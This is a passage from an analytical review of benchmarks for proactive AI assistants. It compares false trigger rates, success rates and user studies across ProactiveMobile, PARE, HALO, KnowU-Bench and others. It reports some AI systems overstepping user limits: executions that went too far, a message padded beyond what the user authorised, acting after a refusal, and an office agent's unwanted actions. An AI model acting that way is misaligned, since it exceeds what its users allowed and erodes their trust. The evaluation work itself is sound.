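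The commands-only format has a success rate (SR) 1.2 points higher than the reasoning-and-recommendation format, but the margin of error is 1.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The reasoning format is the better of the two because its false trigger rate (FTR) is 91 points lower, a gap too large to be due to chance even under the most generous treatment of the missing outputs.

The formula requires the number of no-action moments, which varies by model. Neither Kong and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues report this number, but it can be worked out because both papers give FTR separately for three levels of difficulty and for text and screenshots, and few sets of whole numbers fit all those percentages. The counts that fit are 221 false triggers at 1,606 no-action moments for the trained Qwen model, and 224 at 1,590 for OpenAI's o1.

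### The trained Qwen model against o1

Those counts matter because the paper's main comparison is between these two models. In the first version's main table, the trained Qwen model had the higher SR (19.15% to 15.71%), but o1 had the lower FTR (11.87% to 14.77%), so neither beat the other by the rule above. The supplement had a second set of results for the same models with full information, in which the trained Qwen model did better on both SR (20.82% to 17.02%) and FTR (13.76% to 14.09%). The revision uses this second set in the main table too.

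The choice between the models previously depended on how the two kinds of error were weighted. Qwen now leads on both rates, but its lead on FTR comes from only three false triggers. That gap is 0.3 points, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. An item-by-item comparison is unlikely to make it significant. Even if the models differed at only three no-action moments and Qwen was right at all three, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in four.

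The lead on SR is much more certain, at 3.8 points with a margin of 1.8. Kong and colleagues ran the models with one kind of information removed at a time, which provides a further check.

| Information removed | SR, trained Qwen | SR, o1 | FTR, trained Qwen | FTR, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.82% | 17.02% | 13.76% | 14.09% |
| User profile | 21.18% | 16.07% | 11.05% | 9.43% |
| Device status | 20.98% | 16.04% | 13.96% | 11.68% |
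| World information | 21.31% | 15.55% | 11.57% | 11.72% |
| Recent behaviour | 22.19% | 15.60% | 9.92% | 7.83% |

The trained Qwen model leads on SR in all five rows, while o1 has the lower FTR in three rows and Qwen in two. These runs share the same test items, so they aren't five independent trials. Like the intervals, though, they show a stable order on SR but not on FTR.

A stable lead on SR still doesn't show that the trained Qwen model is more helpful. The lead nearly disappears on the easiest items, where Qwen succeeds 28.65% of the time and o1 27.85%. On easy screenshot items, o1 leads by 22.03% to 10.17%. On function-name accuracy, which ignores the details filled in for each command, o1 leads overall by 54.18% to 45.25%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Part of Qwen's advantage on SR may be that it learned in training how those details are written in the benchmark.

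The table also gives a possible reason why some models interrupt so much. Without the log or screenshots of recent behaviour, GPT-5's FTR falls from 39.20% to 20.98%, and its SR rises slightly, from 11.37% to 12.00%. By the rule, GPT-5 does better without this information. Kong and colleagues attribute the generally small effects of removing information to overlap between the sources. That could explain why SR doesn't fall, but not why FTR nearly halves. Perhaps GPT-5 treats recent activity as unfinished work and offers to continue it.

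### What the intervals leave out

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also changed places between versions. GPT-5 has the higher SR in the revision, 11.37% to 9.62%. The new order looks solid, because the difference is larger than its 1.4-point margin of error and GPT-5 keeps the lead whichever kind of information is removed. But Gemini had the higher SR in the main table of the first version, a few months earlier.

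The interval accounts for chance in the choice of test items. It doesn't account for changes caused by using a different prompt, fixing the scoring program or running the same model again. Kong and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 1, so a model could answer the same question differently each time. They don't report how much the scores vary between runs, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from sampling and how much from scoring. Liu and colleagues averaged three evaluations for their own runs on ProactiveBench, which is an easy improvement. Reporting the spread of the three would be even better.

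Results from small subsets are even less reliable. On the 64 delivery and smart-home items, o1's original FTR of 3.57% (one in 28) has an exact 95% interval of 0.1% to 18%. The revised figure of 13.33% is consistent with four in 30, which gives an interval of about 4% to 31%. The revised figure lies inside the original's interval, and the original lies just below the revised figure's interval, so the apparent fourfold increase may not reflect a real difference. On SR, the trained Qwen model leads o1 in these scenarios by 13 successes to 10.

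### The models of mid-2026

Ding and colleagues tested a newer group of models on *ProactiveMobile*. Several makers have since released stronger models, which these results don't cover. The margins below use no-action counts calculated the same way as for o1. These counts reproduce the published rates to within 0.01 points.

| Model | SR | FTR |
|---|---|---|
| PRPF | 41.15% ± 1.6 | 7.21% ± 1.2 |
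| GPT-5.5 | 33.69% ± 1.5 | 23.84% ± 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.24% ± 1.5 | 26.11% ± 2.3 |
| o3 | 30.87% ± 1.5 | 31.61% ± 2.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22.43% ± 1.4 | 31.64% ± 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.03% ± 1.2 | 61.11% ± 3.0 |
| TongUI-7B | 4.18% ± 0.6 | 18.10% ± 5.1 |

These SRs can't be compared with those of Kong and colleagues, because the two papers appear to give different credit for staying silent. Within each paper, the rule gives the following results for some of the more instructive pairs of models. A positive SR difference and a negative FTR difference both favour the model named first.

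| Pair | SR difference | FTR difference | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.5 ± 2.2 | −2.3 ± 3.2 | Unresolved |
| GPT-5.5 and o3 | +2.8 ± 2.1 | −7.8 ± 3.3 | GPT-5.5 |
| o3 and Kimi K2.5 | +8.4 ± 2.0 | 0.0 ± 3.5 | o3, with FTR tied |
| Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.4 ± 1.8 | −29.5 ± 3.8 | Kimi K2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 and TongUI-7B | +29.5 ± 1.7 | +5.7 ± 5.5 | Depends on costs |
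| Trained Qwen and o1, first version | +3.4 ± 1.7 | +2.9 ± 2.4 | Depends on costs |
| Trained Qwen and o1, revision | +3.8 ± 1.8 | −0.3 ± 2.4 | Trained Qwen, with FTR tied |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, revision | +1.8 ± 1.4 | −35.8 ± 3.7 | GPT-5 |

The order of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is unresolved, but more data could settle it. More data would not settle a real trade-off between the two rates, because the better model then depends on how much each kind of error matters.

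The data needed to compare the first pair more precisely may already exist, because both models answered the same items. A more sensitive test would use only the items where one model succeeded and the other failed. GPT-5.5 had 53 more successes than Claude. If there were fewer than about 730 such items among the 3,660, a lead of 53 would be too large to attribute to chance. Publishing each model's result on each item would let anyone check.

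On text, GPT-5.5 and Claude have nearly the same FTR, at 19.24% and 18.81%. On screenshots, GPT-5.5 has a lower FTR than Claude (33.48% against 41.03%) and a higher SR (18.40% against 15.83%), and both differences are slightly larger than their margins of error. This is some reason to prefer GPT-5.5 for an assistant that watches the screen, but there is almost none for one that reads written logs.

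### TongUI and the switched-off phone

TongUI-7B has a lower FTR than GPT-5.5, but its SR indicates a problem that FTR alone doesn't show. All its function-name matches were apparently silences, so it never chose the right functions when a user needed help. Its FTR is also based on only 221 no-action moments, compared with 1,443 for GPT-5.5.

Still, GPT-5.5 doesn't beat TongUI under the rule, because GPT-5.5 is worse on one of the published rates. The rule is very lenient toward assistants that rarely act. An assistant that never acts has an FTR of zero, so no assistant that ever interrupts wrongly can beat it, however useful that assistant is.

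TongUI does worse than an assistant that always stays silent. Neither meets any needs, but TongUI makes 40 false triggers and the silent assistant makes none. Any assistant should have to beat the silent one before its FTR counts in its favour. To do that, it must take at least some right actions, and whether it takes enough depends on how bad false triggers and missed needs are for the user.

### Separating help from silence

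Apart from TongUI, the mid-2026 models in the table with a higher SR nearly always have a lower FTR. This is probably partly because the two rates overlap when SR credits correct silence.

The false detection and missed need rates that Li and colleagues use in *PROEVENT* don't overlap in this way. *ProactiveMobile* has no such pair, but a rough substitute can be worked out from its function-name accuracy. Subtracting the correct silences from the function-name matches leaves the actions with the right functions.

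GPT-5.5's name accuracy of 47.71% means 1,746 matches in 3,660 items. It triggered falsely at 344 of its 1,443 no-action moments and was correctly silent at the other 1,099. Subtracting those 1,099 from the 1,746 matches leaves 647 actions with the right functions. The same subtraction for the other models gives this table, ordered by false triggers.

| Model | Tested by | Actions with the right functions | False triggers |
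|---|---|---|---|
| PRPF | Ding and colleagues | 417 | 124 |
| Trained Qwen | Kong and colleagues | 271 | 221 |
| o1 | Kong and colleagues | 617 | 224 |
| GPT-5.5 | Ding and colleagues | 647 | 344 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Ding and colleagues | 651 | 372 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Ding and colleagues | 246 | 435 |
| o3 | Ding and colleagues | 701 | 445 |
| GPT-5 | Kong and colleagues | about 476 | 519 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ding and colleagues | 560 | 641 |
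| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kong and colleagues | 907 | 833 |

The figure for PRPF is consistent with the error analysis by Ding and colleagues. Outside the 1,720 no-action moments, PRPF chose the wrong functions at 627 moments, stayed silent at 889 and gave unreadable output at 7. Together with the 417 it got right, these add up to 1,940, the number of moments left.

Several clear rankings now become trade-offs. On the published rates, PRPF beats every other model that Ding and colleagues tested. Here it has by far the fewest false triggers, but GPT-5.5 chose the right functions 230 more times than PRPF did. PRPF is the better choice for a user who hates interruptions, and GPT-5.5 may be better for one who wants the help. The published rates also put Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a clear order, but choosing between them is now a trade-off because Gemini chose the right functions more than twice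 as often as Kimi.

The trained Qwen model's win over o1 on SR looks the weakest of all. The two models had almost the same number of false triggers, but o1 chose the right functions 617 times and Qwen only 271. Qwen's higher SR was the most stable result in the paper, and the ranking is statistically sound, but it may still be a poor guide to which model helps more people.

On the raw counts, no model in the table has both more right actions and fewer false triggers than any of these six: PRPF, o1, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In that order, each has more right actions and more false triggers than the one before. We would expect this pattern from assistants with similar judgement but different thresholds for acting, though nobody has tested this explanation by varying the models' thresholds. GPT-5.5 and Claude drop off the list once chance is taken into account, because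 each has only about 30 more right actions than o1, too small a lead to trust, and at least 120 more false triggers.

There are reasons to doubt that o1, the oldest of those three, is the best. The two papers may have used different prompts. More importantly, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to build the test and were among the six models that proposed its accepted answers. None of the mid-2026 models helped to write the test, so they may lose points for sensible offers that the older models didn't think of, and for speaking up where the older models saw no need. However, helping to write the test doesn't guarantee a good score, since GPT-4o also proposed answers and has an FTR of 65.32%.

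Checking only function names is also a lenient standard, because an offer to book a taxi to the wrong airport would pass. On screenshots, where SR seems to leave out most silences and does check such details, GPT-5.5 leads PRPF by only 18.40% to 17.19%, a difference of 1.2 points with a margin of error of 2.5. The two may therefore be tied once details count, while GPT-5.5's screenshot FTR is nearly twice PRPF's. For an assistant that reads the screen and fills in the details itself, the evidence favours PRPF. If the user will check and correct the details, GPT-5.5's 230 additional right choices deserve more weight against its 220 additional false triggers.

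## Testing live behaviour over many steps

Some faults in a proactive assistant show up only when a tester runs it through a sequence of events, ideally with a user who reacts to what it does. Suppose a phone offers to cool the flat at four o'clock, while its owner is still at work, and the owner says no. The phone asks again five minutes later, and five minutes after that it switches the air conditioner on without asking. A test that scored each moment separately would count three false triggers. It wouldn't show that the first offer was a good idea at a bad time, that the phone ignored a refusal when it asked again, or that it went further than the owner had allowed when it switched the air conditioner on.

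Several benchmarks from 2026 do part of this. They differ most in whether the user can answer back.

### A simulated user who answers back

In PARE, a language model plays the phone's user. The assistant sees what the user does and can read every app directly, but it can't change anything until the user accepts a proposal. It then carries out the task and goes back to watching.

Nathani and colleagues ran each assistant four times on each of the 143 scenarios, which last up to ten turns. The success rate is the share of runs that achieve the user's goal. The last column below is the proposal rate multiplied by the share of proposals that the user didn't accept.

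| Assistant | Success rate | Scenarios with success in all four runs | Proposal rate | Acceptance rate | Unaccepted proposals per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% | 6.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 78.2% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 70.2% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 11.9% | 16.5% | 71.2% | 4.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 6.3% | 20.5% | 63.7% | 7.4 |
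| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 58.4% | 9.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 0.7% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 11.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet tie on success rate, but Gemini 3 Flash makes more than twice as many unaccepted proposals. Gemma bothers the user more than any other model, despite having the second-lowest proposal rate, because so few of its proposals are good.

All these assistants were unreliable across repeated runs. Claude succeeded at least once in 60.8% of scenarios but every time in only 18.2%. If an assistant notices the message about soap one day but misses a similar one the next, the user still has to read every message.

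PARE's evidence about timing comes from proposals that the user set aside to check the facts first, for example because the assistant had read a whole email and the user had seen only a notification. The user did this with 17.8% of Claude's proposals, 23.4% of GPT-5's and 74.7% of Gemma's. If the assistant had waited a turn or two before proposing, the user might have accepted. In most of these cases the simulation's ten turns ran out before the user decided, so a longer simulation would probably raise the acceptance rates somewhat.

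The results also depend on which model plays the user. Nathani and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for the main results and tried two other models on 50 of the scenarios. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a much stricter user, accepting 49.5% of the Claude assistant's proposals where GPT-5-mini accepted 79.8%. The ranking of the assistants by success rate changes with the user model, although the paper reports that it stays the same. Claude has a higher success rate than Gemini 3 Flash when GPT-5-mini is the user (45.5% to 35.0%), but a lower one when the small Qwen model is (36.5% to 44.5%). Claude had the highest acceptance rate with all three user models, so that result looks more reliable than the success ranking.

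### Acting, staying silent and stopping

*KnowU-Bench* runs on an emulated Android phone, where the agent must tap and type through real app screens. Its 64 proactive tasks put four invented users (a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother) in the same situations. When a user arrives at the office in the morning, for example, the agent may need to order coffee for one user but do nothing for another, depending on each user's routine, which it must work out from a log of past phone use. The agent can act, ask first or do nothing. If it asks, a simulated user accepts or refuses.

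The benchmark reports three rates. The act rate is how often the agent steps in when it should. The silent rate is how often it does nothing when it should do nothing, so the false trigger rate (FTR) is 100% minus the silent rate. The stop rate is how often the agent gives up after a refusal.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best act rate, acting in 70.8% of the cases that called for action. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, had the best silent rate, 73.7%, which means a false trigger rate of 26.3%, but its act rate was only 31.8%. The published success rates correspond to 44 of the 64 tasks for Claude and 40 for Qwen. These are close, even though Claude acted more than twice as often when action was called for.

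Another Qwen model, Qwen3.5-122B, had the best stop rate, 83.3%, but succeeded at only 12 of the 64 tasks. Stop rates are hard to compare between models because an agent can stop only after it has made an offer and been refused. An agent that rarely asks, or makes only welcome offers, may face few refusals.

The failures of Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how small these numbers can get. In *KnowU-Bench*, it failed 20 proactive tasks. Of these failures, 12 (60%) were unwarranted interventions, 4 (20%) were false passivity (doing nothing when it should have acted), 3 (15%) were mistakes in operating the phone and 1 (5%) was an action after a refusal. The first two counts make it fairly clear that Claude tends to do too much. The single action after a refusal shows that the fault occurs, but one case is too few to estimate how often.

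### Keeping a whole event right

*PROEVENT* tests an assistant that maintains a timetable from chat messages. Li and colleagues divide the chats into fixed windows of time, and after each window the assistant can add, change or delete events. An event counts as a success only if the time, place, participants and other details are all correct at the end. They stop tracking an event after the first wrong change, so one mistake can make the whole event a failure. An assistant that handled each change correctly 90% of the time would get only 59% of events that need five changes right (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

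DeepSeek-R1 had the highest success rate, with 57.7% of events and 27.2% of complete timetables correct. GPT-5.1 got 57.3% and 26.7%, a gap too small to matter over 1,279 cases. The two differed much more in how often they made unneeded changes. GPT-5.1 made a change at 24.0% of the steps that needed none, the lowest rate of any system in the test, compared with 42.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Human participants never made an unneeded change and got 94.4% of events right.

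Event success is a weak guide to restraint. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a change at 96.5% of the steps that needed none, yet still got 47.0% of events right. Two different prompts for this model separate eagerness from judgement:

| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unneeded changes | Missed needs | Events right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 96.5% | 21.9% | 47.0% |
| Prompt to be more proactive | 96.9% | 1.4% | 47.6% |
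| Prompt to reason first about whether to respond | 26.5% | 8.5% | 56.9% |

The proactive prompt nearly eliminated missed needs but hardly improved the timetable. Reasoning first reduced both kinds of error, so it did more than make the model cautious. (The paper's text gives a higher rate of unneeded changes for this prompt, 40.8%, but still a large improvement.)

Some of the remaining errors are wrong changes, which are not included in either timing rate. When a user, Jerry, writes that he won't attend an activity, the assistant should delete it from his timetable. Models often just removed him from the list of participants and left the event in place, so he would still get a reminder for it.

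### How far to go

An assistant can choose a good moment and still do too much. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 annotators grade 8,000 responses from ten models on both timing and strength. The models worked with the simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts and wallet of 50 invented people, and could search their files and databases. Each of the 400 scenarios has four to six events. At a given point in a scenario, the model receives the events so far, can look up more information, and gives one response.

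The annotators sorted the responses into four levels:

- **Observing:** the model looks but does nothing that the user would notice.
- **Attention:** it points something out, usually with a notification.
- **Preparation:** it gets something ready, such as a draft email.
- **Execution:** it does something with outside effects, such as sending the email or paying a bill.

They then accepted or rejected each response. For a rejected action, they recorded whether it came too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much. Of the 3,575 rejected responses, 2,188 (61%) came too early, did too much or both. Early actions were almost three times as common as late ones.

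Models misjudged how much to do even when they acted at the right time. Among well-timed actions that the annotators rejected, 53% of the notifications gave too little help, while 76% of the executions went too far. In one scenario, the user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive. Recording only the action level would miss this difference, because both models sent a message.

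The published percentages can be converted into counts, because each model gave 800 responses. Here "silence" means observing without acting.

| Model | Acceptable responses | Accepted actions | Rejected actions | Accepted silences | Rejected silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 583 | 401 | 158 | 182 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 558 | 358 | 188 | 200 | 54 |
| Grok 4.7 | 522 | 500 | 271 | 22 | 7 |
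| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 453 | 433 | 346 | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 446 | 416 | 353 | 30 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 441 | 438 | 359 | 3 | 0 |

On accepted actions alone, Grok 4.7 would rank first of the ten models, Gemini 3.8 Flash fifth and Claude Opus 5.5 eighth. The two models that lead on overall acceptability do so because of the cases in which they took no action. Grok took 99 more actions that the annotators accepted than Gemini 3.8 Flash did, and 113 more that they rejected. Which of the two is better depends on how much a user minds the rejected actions.

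Acting more often isn't bad in itself. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of models at points where both had responded. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its acceptability was 15 points lower. Qwen3.8-27B acted 27 points more often than Qwen3.5-9B, but its acceptability was 14 points higher, because the smaller model had often done nothing, or too little, when the user needed help.

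Checking the data before notifying the user seems to help. The annotators accepted 59% of notifications sent after the model had read the contents of a file or database, compared with 41% of the others. The gap narrows to about nine points after controlling for the model and the situation, and part of the remaining gap may exist because models look things up when there is something to find.

HALO can't measure nagging. The software resets the simulated apps before each response, so a model's earlier reminder has no effect on later steps, and nobody can refuse the model's help.

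### Voices and shared spaces

A spoken interruption is harder to ignore than a notification, so false triggers matter even more for voice assistants. *From Reactive to Proactive* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) introduced ProVoice-Bench, a set of 1,182 synthetic recordings. In about half of them, the assistant should stay silent. In two of the four tasks, the user has told the assistant to wait for a topic in conversation or a sound such as an alarm. Labels for these tasks depend less on taste because the topic or sound either occurs or doesn't. The other two tasks are noticing an unstated need and correcting someone who contradicts the records on the user's phone.

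Step-Audio-R1 spoke up in 94.1% of the recordings where it should have, the highest recall in the test, but also in 86.6% of those where it should have stayed silent. When it reasoned before answering, its recall fell to 87.6% and its false trigger rate to 29.1%. Qwen3-Omni with reasoning had a lower false trigger rate, 16.9%, but also a lower recall, 74.2%.

Reasoning raised the FTR when the assistant was listening for a sound, from 36% to 68% for Step-Audio-R1, from 40% to 68% for Qwen3-Omni and from 11% to 53% for MiMo-Audio. Xu and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps a model that reasons at length about a faint noise is more likely to conclude that it is the alarm.

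ProVoice-Bench also has a combined score for timing and content, called response accuracy. The published figures show that it gives nearly full credit for correct silence, so an assistant that never spoke would score close to 50%. Step-Audio-R1 without reasoning scored lower than that, at 39.3%.

*PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five real-time services on what a service robot sees and hears in places such as shops and lobbies. The services received a continuous stream of video and sound, with no cue to speak. The table shows how often each one spoke in three kinds of scene.

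| Service | Someone seems to need help | Someone is at risk | Silence is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime | 29% | 49% | 66% |
| Qwen Omni | 25% | 31% | 50% |
| MOSS | 34% | 20% | 42% |
| Gemini Live | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Doubao | 19% | 24% | 22% |

GPT Realtime gave the most warnings but was also the most intrusive. Doubao interrupted least and missed about three-quarters of the hazards. Every service spoke at least slightly more often when it should have stayed silent than when someone seemed to need help. Only 50 scenes called for silence, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but GPT Realtime's gap is too large for that.

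The services are built for conversation, so they tend to reply when somebody stops talking and may not have been judging whether anyone needed help. The scenes that call for silence include people chatting with each other. In a separate part of the benchmark, GPT Realtime started a response after 72% of sounds that weren't requests to it, such as background speech and coughs, although some of those responses may have been harmless acknowledgements. When asked aloud at the end of a scene whether to step in, GPT Realtime could usually tell that nobody needed help, averaging 2.58 out of 3 on the scenes that call for silence.

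The services handled refusals better. In scenes where a person turns down an offer, a service scores 3 if it briefly accepts the refusal and leaves, 2 if it accepts but then offers something more, and 1 if it keeps pressing. The five services averaged between 2.53 and 2.66 when they spoke. These results come from replayed recordings, so the people in them can't get annoyed or refuse a second time. Feng and colleagues have also designed a version in which people respond to the robot.

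### False triggers per hour

A continuous stream has no natural points at which the assistant should decide whether to act, so someone has to choose how often the software polls it, or gives it a chance to act. That choice can change the false trigger rate even when the user's experience stays the same.

Suppose a phone's owner wants no help for an hour, but spends four separate five-minute stretches browsing a shopping app, which could prompt an assistant to offer help. One assistant makes one offer per stretch, then stays quiet until the owner does something else. Another makes an offer every time the software polls it during a stretch.

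| Polling | Polls in the hour | Offers once per stretch: false triggers | FTR | Offers at every poll: false triggers | FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes | 12 | 4 | 33% | 4 | 33% |
| Every minute | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 20 | 33% |
| Every second | 3,600 | 4 | 0.1% | 1,200 | 33% |

The owner of the first phone gets four unwanted offers in every row, but the FTR falls from 33% to 0.1%. A developer could publish that as a 300-fold improvement, though the owner would notice no difference. The second assistant has the same FTR in every row, while its offers go from irritating to nonstop. False triggers per hour match what both owners experience, staying constant for the first assistant and rising for the second.

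*Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people doing physical tasks, such as making a badge, with instructions from a headset. A proactive headset should give the next instruction as soon as the current step is complete. Polling a model once a second produced 32,304 polls over 1,179 steps, which lasted almost nine hours in total.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, using video, gave the right answer at 82.6% of the polls, the highest accuracy in the main results. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it answered "yes", meaning the step was complete, at between 10% and 21% of the polls where the step was incomplete. But a single wrong "yes" triggers the next instruction, and an average step lasts 27 polls. The first "yes" came at the wrong time in 47.9% of steps, which is about 565 mistimed instructions, or 63 an hour.

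Andrist and colleagues also let the models set their own pace. The model estimated how long a step would take, waited that long, and then checked whether the person had finished or needed more time. With this method, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate fell to 11.0% of steps, or roughly 14 errors an hour. But it also saved less time, 31.9% of what perfect timing would have saved, down from 45.3%. The version that was most accurate and saved the most time was therefore among the worst on restraint.

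Checking less often didn't help every model. Given the same kinds of information, GPT-5.4 went wrong in 22.3% of steps when polled every second and in 32.3% when it chose when to check. A simple timer that waited ten seconds longer than an expert had needed for the step, and used no other information, went wrong in 18.7% of steps.

These hourly figures are estimates, because a real headset that gave an instruction too early would have changed what the person did next. They also apply only to people in the middle of a task. An assistant will make fewer false triggers per hour while its owner is asleep, so a paper that reports an hourly rate should also describe what the users were doing. The conversion itself is simple:

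false triggers per hour = FTR × no-action moments per hour

An FTR of 1% means about one false trigger every two hours if there are 50 no-action moments an hour, but 36 every hour if there are 3,600. Evaluations should report both the FTR and the hourly rate, because an assistant can have a low hourly rate just by running rarely. They should also count separately any offers that repeat an earlier one or follow a refusal, since making the same unwanted offer four times is probably more annoying than making four different ones.

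## From test scores to a day of use

Phone owners notice how many times a day the assistant interrupts them and how often the interruption was worth it. A false trigger rate (FTR) of 7% is not enough to calculate either number. The calculation also requires the assistant's success rate, the number of decision moments in a day, and the number of those moments when the user wants help.

Suppose a day has 500 decision moments, about one every two minutes for someone awake for 16 hours, and the user wants help at 10 of them. A bolder assistant takes the right action at 40% of those 10 moments and has an FTR of 7%, compared with 20% and 2% for a quieter one. For simplicity, suppose both stay silent at the rest of the 10.

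The bolder assistant helps 0.40 × 10 = 4 times and triggers falsely 0.07 × 490 ≈ 34 times. The quieter one helps twice and triggers falsely about 10 times. The table also shows results for both assistants over 500 moments when two-thirds call for help, close to the mix in *ProactiveMobile*.

| | Bolder, day of use | Quieter, day of use | Bolder, test mix | Quieter, test mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
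| Helpful actions | 4 | 2 | 133 | 67 |
| Missed needs | 6 | 8 | 200 | 267 |
| False triggers | 34 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Share of actions the user wanted | 10% | 17% | 92% | 95% |
| Success rate, if correct silence counts | 92% | 96% | 58% | 46% |

Both assistants have higher precision on the test mix than over a day of use, because precision rises with the share of cases where the user needs help. The assistant that acts more often has a success rate 12 points above the other's on the test mix, but 4 points below it over the day of use. A phone that did nothing that day would have a success rate of 98%, higher than either assistant's.

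The bolder assistant takes two more helpful actions a day but also produces about 24 more false triggers, or about 12 for each extra helpful action. On the test mix, it takes eight extra helpful actions for each extra false trigger. Whether 12 interruptions are worthwhile depends on how valuable the help is. Many people would dismiss a dozen messages to get $300 back on a television, but few would do so for a dinner menu.

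For the user to want half of its actions, the bolder assistant could make only 4 false triggers a day, an FTR of 0.8%. Benchmarks of the usual size can barely measure a rate that low. On the 1,250 no-action moments in *ProactiveMobile*, 0.8% is 10 false triggers, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.5%, or from about two to seven false triggers in a day of use.

The test mix also exaggerates the importance of wrong actions. If the bolder assistant responded to 20% of needs with the wrong action, that would add 2 unwanted actions to the 34 on the day of use, but 67 to the 12 on the test mix. A developer relying on the test would focus on improving what the assistant does, even though nearly all the unwanted actions on the day of use come from bad timing.

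The result depends heavily on the assumption of ten needs in 500 moments. With 50 needs, the user would want 39% of the bolder assistant's actions and 53% of the quieter one's. The false trigger rate in daily use may also differ from the rate in the test, because a real day is full of easy moments.

When an alarm warns of a rare event, false alarms can far outnumber true ones. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* covers 315 alerts that a West African air traffic control system gave over 11 months, each warning that two aircraft might come too close. Experts judged that 313 of them (99.4%) were false. Part of the cause was a fault in how the system combined aircraft positions. But because only two alerts were true, even a twentieth as many false alarms would have meant about eight for each true one.

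### What false triggers cost people

The clearest evidence on how much interruptions bother people comes from *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; presented at the CHI conference in 2025), a study in which 65 students solved programming tasks. Each student spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three proactive assistants.

The standard version offered three suggestions once the student had been idle for five seconds and at least 20 seconds had passed since the last suggestion or other interaction. A second version could also preview a suggestion as an edit to the student's code. The "persistent" version cut the 20-second wait to five seconds and offered five suggestions at a time.

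| Version | Increase in test cases passed, compared with the chatbot | Students who preferred it to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

The persistent version improved the students' code about as much as the version with previews. But fewer than half the students wanted it, and some called it "distracting" and "annoying". The two versions would have scored about the same in an evaluation that measured only the finished work.

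Students opened more suggestions per task with the persistent version than with the standard one (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1). We'd expect this if frequent suggestions take up attention without being more useful, but neither difference was statistically significant. The persistent version also lacked some of the instructions that guided the other versions' suggestions, so frequency wasn't the only change. The ordinary chatbot couldn't see the student's code, so some of the gain over it may have come from seeing the code rather than from proactivity.

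Yang and colleagues' survey of 20 ProAgent volunteers was more favourable. None called the smart-glasses assistant intrusive, and 85% said they would use it in daily life. But they rated help that the system had produced for recorded situations, so it never interrupted their conversations or delayed them. Nine in ten had never used a proactive assistant, so they may have been judging the appeal of the idea as much as the product.

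Another of their results is more relevant to what a wearer would put up with. ProAgent holds a message back unless the wearer keeps looking at the same thing, and it drops a message that closely resembles a recent one. When Yang and colleagues removed these checks, the number of reminders nearly doubled but F1 hardly changed, so two versions with similar F1 scores may not interrupt equally often.

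The longest of these deployments was Team Agent, an AI "teammate" that more than 20 teams at Google used over five months. It could read a team's chats and documents, and it filed bug reports, scheduled meetings and commented on documents without being asked. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Google researchers Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 of those teams. Eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less. The researchers deliberately picked both enthusiasts and critics, so the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often.

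Several of the agent's unwanted actions did more than briefly distract people. In one team, the agent treated differences between versions of a document as errors and commented on them, and some developers stopped work the next morning to deal with the notifications. Another team ended up with documents that nobody had wanted or opened. The agent also offered to set up a meeting between two people who were content to argue in the chat, and they had to awkwardly turn down a meeting with each other.

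FTR would count each of these as one false trigger, however many people it interrupted. One participant also said that when the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed that someone was handling it and said nothing. A false trigger can thus create a missed need where a person would otherwise have helped, and FTR would not measure this effect.

Participants were slow to regain trust in the agent. One learned early on "not to trust it" and began ignoring it, while another felt they had to watch everything it did. Some people moved sensitive conversations to chats the agent couldn't read.

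### Crying wolf

Researchers who study alarms call this kind of reaction the "cry wolf" effect. After enough false alarms, people respond more slowly or not at all. The researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting it when it is silent. In the simplest theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

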